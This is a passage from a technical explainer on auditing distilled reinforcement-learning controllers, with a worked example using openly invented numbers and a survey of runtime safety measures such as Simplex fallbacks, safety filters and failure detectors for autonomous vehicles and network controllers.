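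The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap in the worst scenarios. After three rounds of searching and adding rules, new searches found average gaps of only 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park. The rules also slightly improved performance on normal traffic, whereas retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios sometimes worsened it, raising Sage's gap to as much as 15 times the original. The rules were less effective against some scenarios from other search methods, removing only 22% of Pensieve's gap and 36% of Park's in one such set.

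Hè and colleagues prove that the regret they find is a lower bound on the worst case, and that it is close to the worst case if the search and the references are nearly optimal. Nothing guarantees that the search is nearly optimal, so a small remaining gap may mean the controller is safe or the search missed a worse case. For Pensieve, the reference chooses video quality knowing the bandwidth of the next few segments. No real controller has that information, so some of Pensieve's regret may be unavoidable.

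REGUARD doesn't use action values, so its results don't show whether near-ties caused the failures. Park's tendency to choose slow servers looks more like a systematic error than an effect of near-ties.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

Engineers can combine these methods to audit a distilled controller. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a student network has learned from a teacher's table of action values and drives a vehicle. The engineers have a simulator and 10,000 states that they kept out of training.

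They first take 0.15 as the student's typical error, because in 99% of the held-out states every estimate is within 0.15 of the teacher's value. The other 1% may contain errors of any size, so 0.15 isn't an upper bound.

Next, they let the student drive for 100,000 decisions and look up the teacher's values for each state it visits. In 30,000 of these states, the gap is below 0.3, twice the typical error. They also select the states with a large spread, whatever their gap.

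The simulator then runs three times from each selected state, forcing the teacher's best, second-best and worst actions in turn. The student drives on after each forced action. The harm of the second-best or worst action is the difference between its return and the best action's return. Using the teacher's best action as the baseline avoids the blind spot in Grushin and colleagues' definition.

| Kind of state | Visits | Gap | Spread | Student's wrong choices in held-out states | Harm of second-best | Harm of worst |
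|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 29,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bend | 69,990 | 2 | 5 | 0.1% | 2 | 5 |
| Fork | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 10%, all to the right | 4.6 | 100 |
| Gate | 10 | 100 | 100 | 20% (2 of 10) | 100 | 100 |

In the forced runs at the fork, the student hits the wall of the narrow right branch 5% of the time, which raises the harm to 4.6. The teacher's gap of 0.1 does not reflect this danger.

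Finally, the engineers multiply the probability of a wrong choice by its harm:

| Kind of state | Probability × harm | Multiplied by visits | Crashes per 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 20 | 200 | 2 |
| Fork | 0.46 | 460 | 5 |
| Open road | 0.04 | 1,160 | 0 |
| Bend | 0.002 | 140 | 0 |

Which states to repair first depends on the goal. The student loses the most reward on the open road, a single visit to a gate is the most dangerous, and forks cause the most crashes. An audit limited to narrow gaps would have missed the gates, and one that counted only the teacher's gap as harm would have scored the forks 0.01 instead of 0.46. The scores don't add up to the student's total loss, because the harm at a fork includes later mistakes on the narrow branch.

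The rarest states also have the least certain scores. With two wrong choices at ten gates, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%. The student never drove into the pillar at the 500 held-out forks, but this is compatible with a rate of 0.6%. At a harm of 100, that rate would add 0.6 to the fork's score, more than the error the audit found. About 3,000 forks without such a mistake would reduce this possible addition to 0.1.

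### Intervening while the controller runs

If an audit finds states that retraining can't fix, one option is for the system to defer to the teacher during operation when the student's choice looks doubtful. In the invented example, deferring whenever the estimated gap is below 0.3 would use the teacher for about 30% of decisions, mostly on the open road, and could miss a gate where the student picks the wrong action with a large estimated gap. Deferring when the estimated spread is above 10 would use the teacher for about 1% of decisions, at the forks and gates. Both rules require a teacher that is available and fast enough during operation, but teachers are often distilled because they are too large or too slow.

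Another option is a simpler fallback controller. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the standard design, called Simplex, in which a verified controller takes over from a more capable one when safety is threatened. This works only if the fallback takes over while it can still prevent an accident. For example, a vehicle heading for a wall at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If detecting the danger and switching controllers takes half a second, the system must start reacting at least 15 metres from the wall. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the design needs rules for handing control back, because repeated switching between the controllers can create a new danger.

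A *safety filter* checks every proposed action and changes it as little as possible. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel over a short period and adjusts the action so that at least one of them should still work. In its simulations, this method had fewer failures than filters with a single fallback, and the calculation took milliseconds. REGUARD's rules take even less computing time. Sage used about half of its 10-millisecond time limit with them and 41% without them.

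*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a filter may approve an action it should block if it uses the same faulty camera or map as the controller it checks. The GPS error that sends a car into a wall would also mislead a filter that relies on the same GPS.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) describes a failure detector whose calibration limits false alarms on successful runs but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures. Operators who find the alarms annoying may raise the threshold, which reduces interventions and can hide a decline in safety.

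In principle, a verified filter and fallback would let engineers replace the learned controller without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that a widely used way of certifying such systems does not make this possible. A new controller may also reach different states, including some from which the fallback can't recover. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore recommends checking detection, delays and recovery together after any change to the controller, the monitor or the fallback.

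A filter can also fail by intervening too often. Stopping the vehicle whenever safety is uncertain prevents collisions but may leave it stranded, like the vehicle that kept waiting at a green light. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting false alarms, delays, completed tasks and successful recoveries alongside safety. The driving framework goes further by checking whether each command still lets the vehicle reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.
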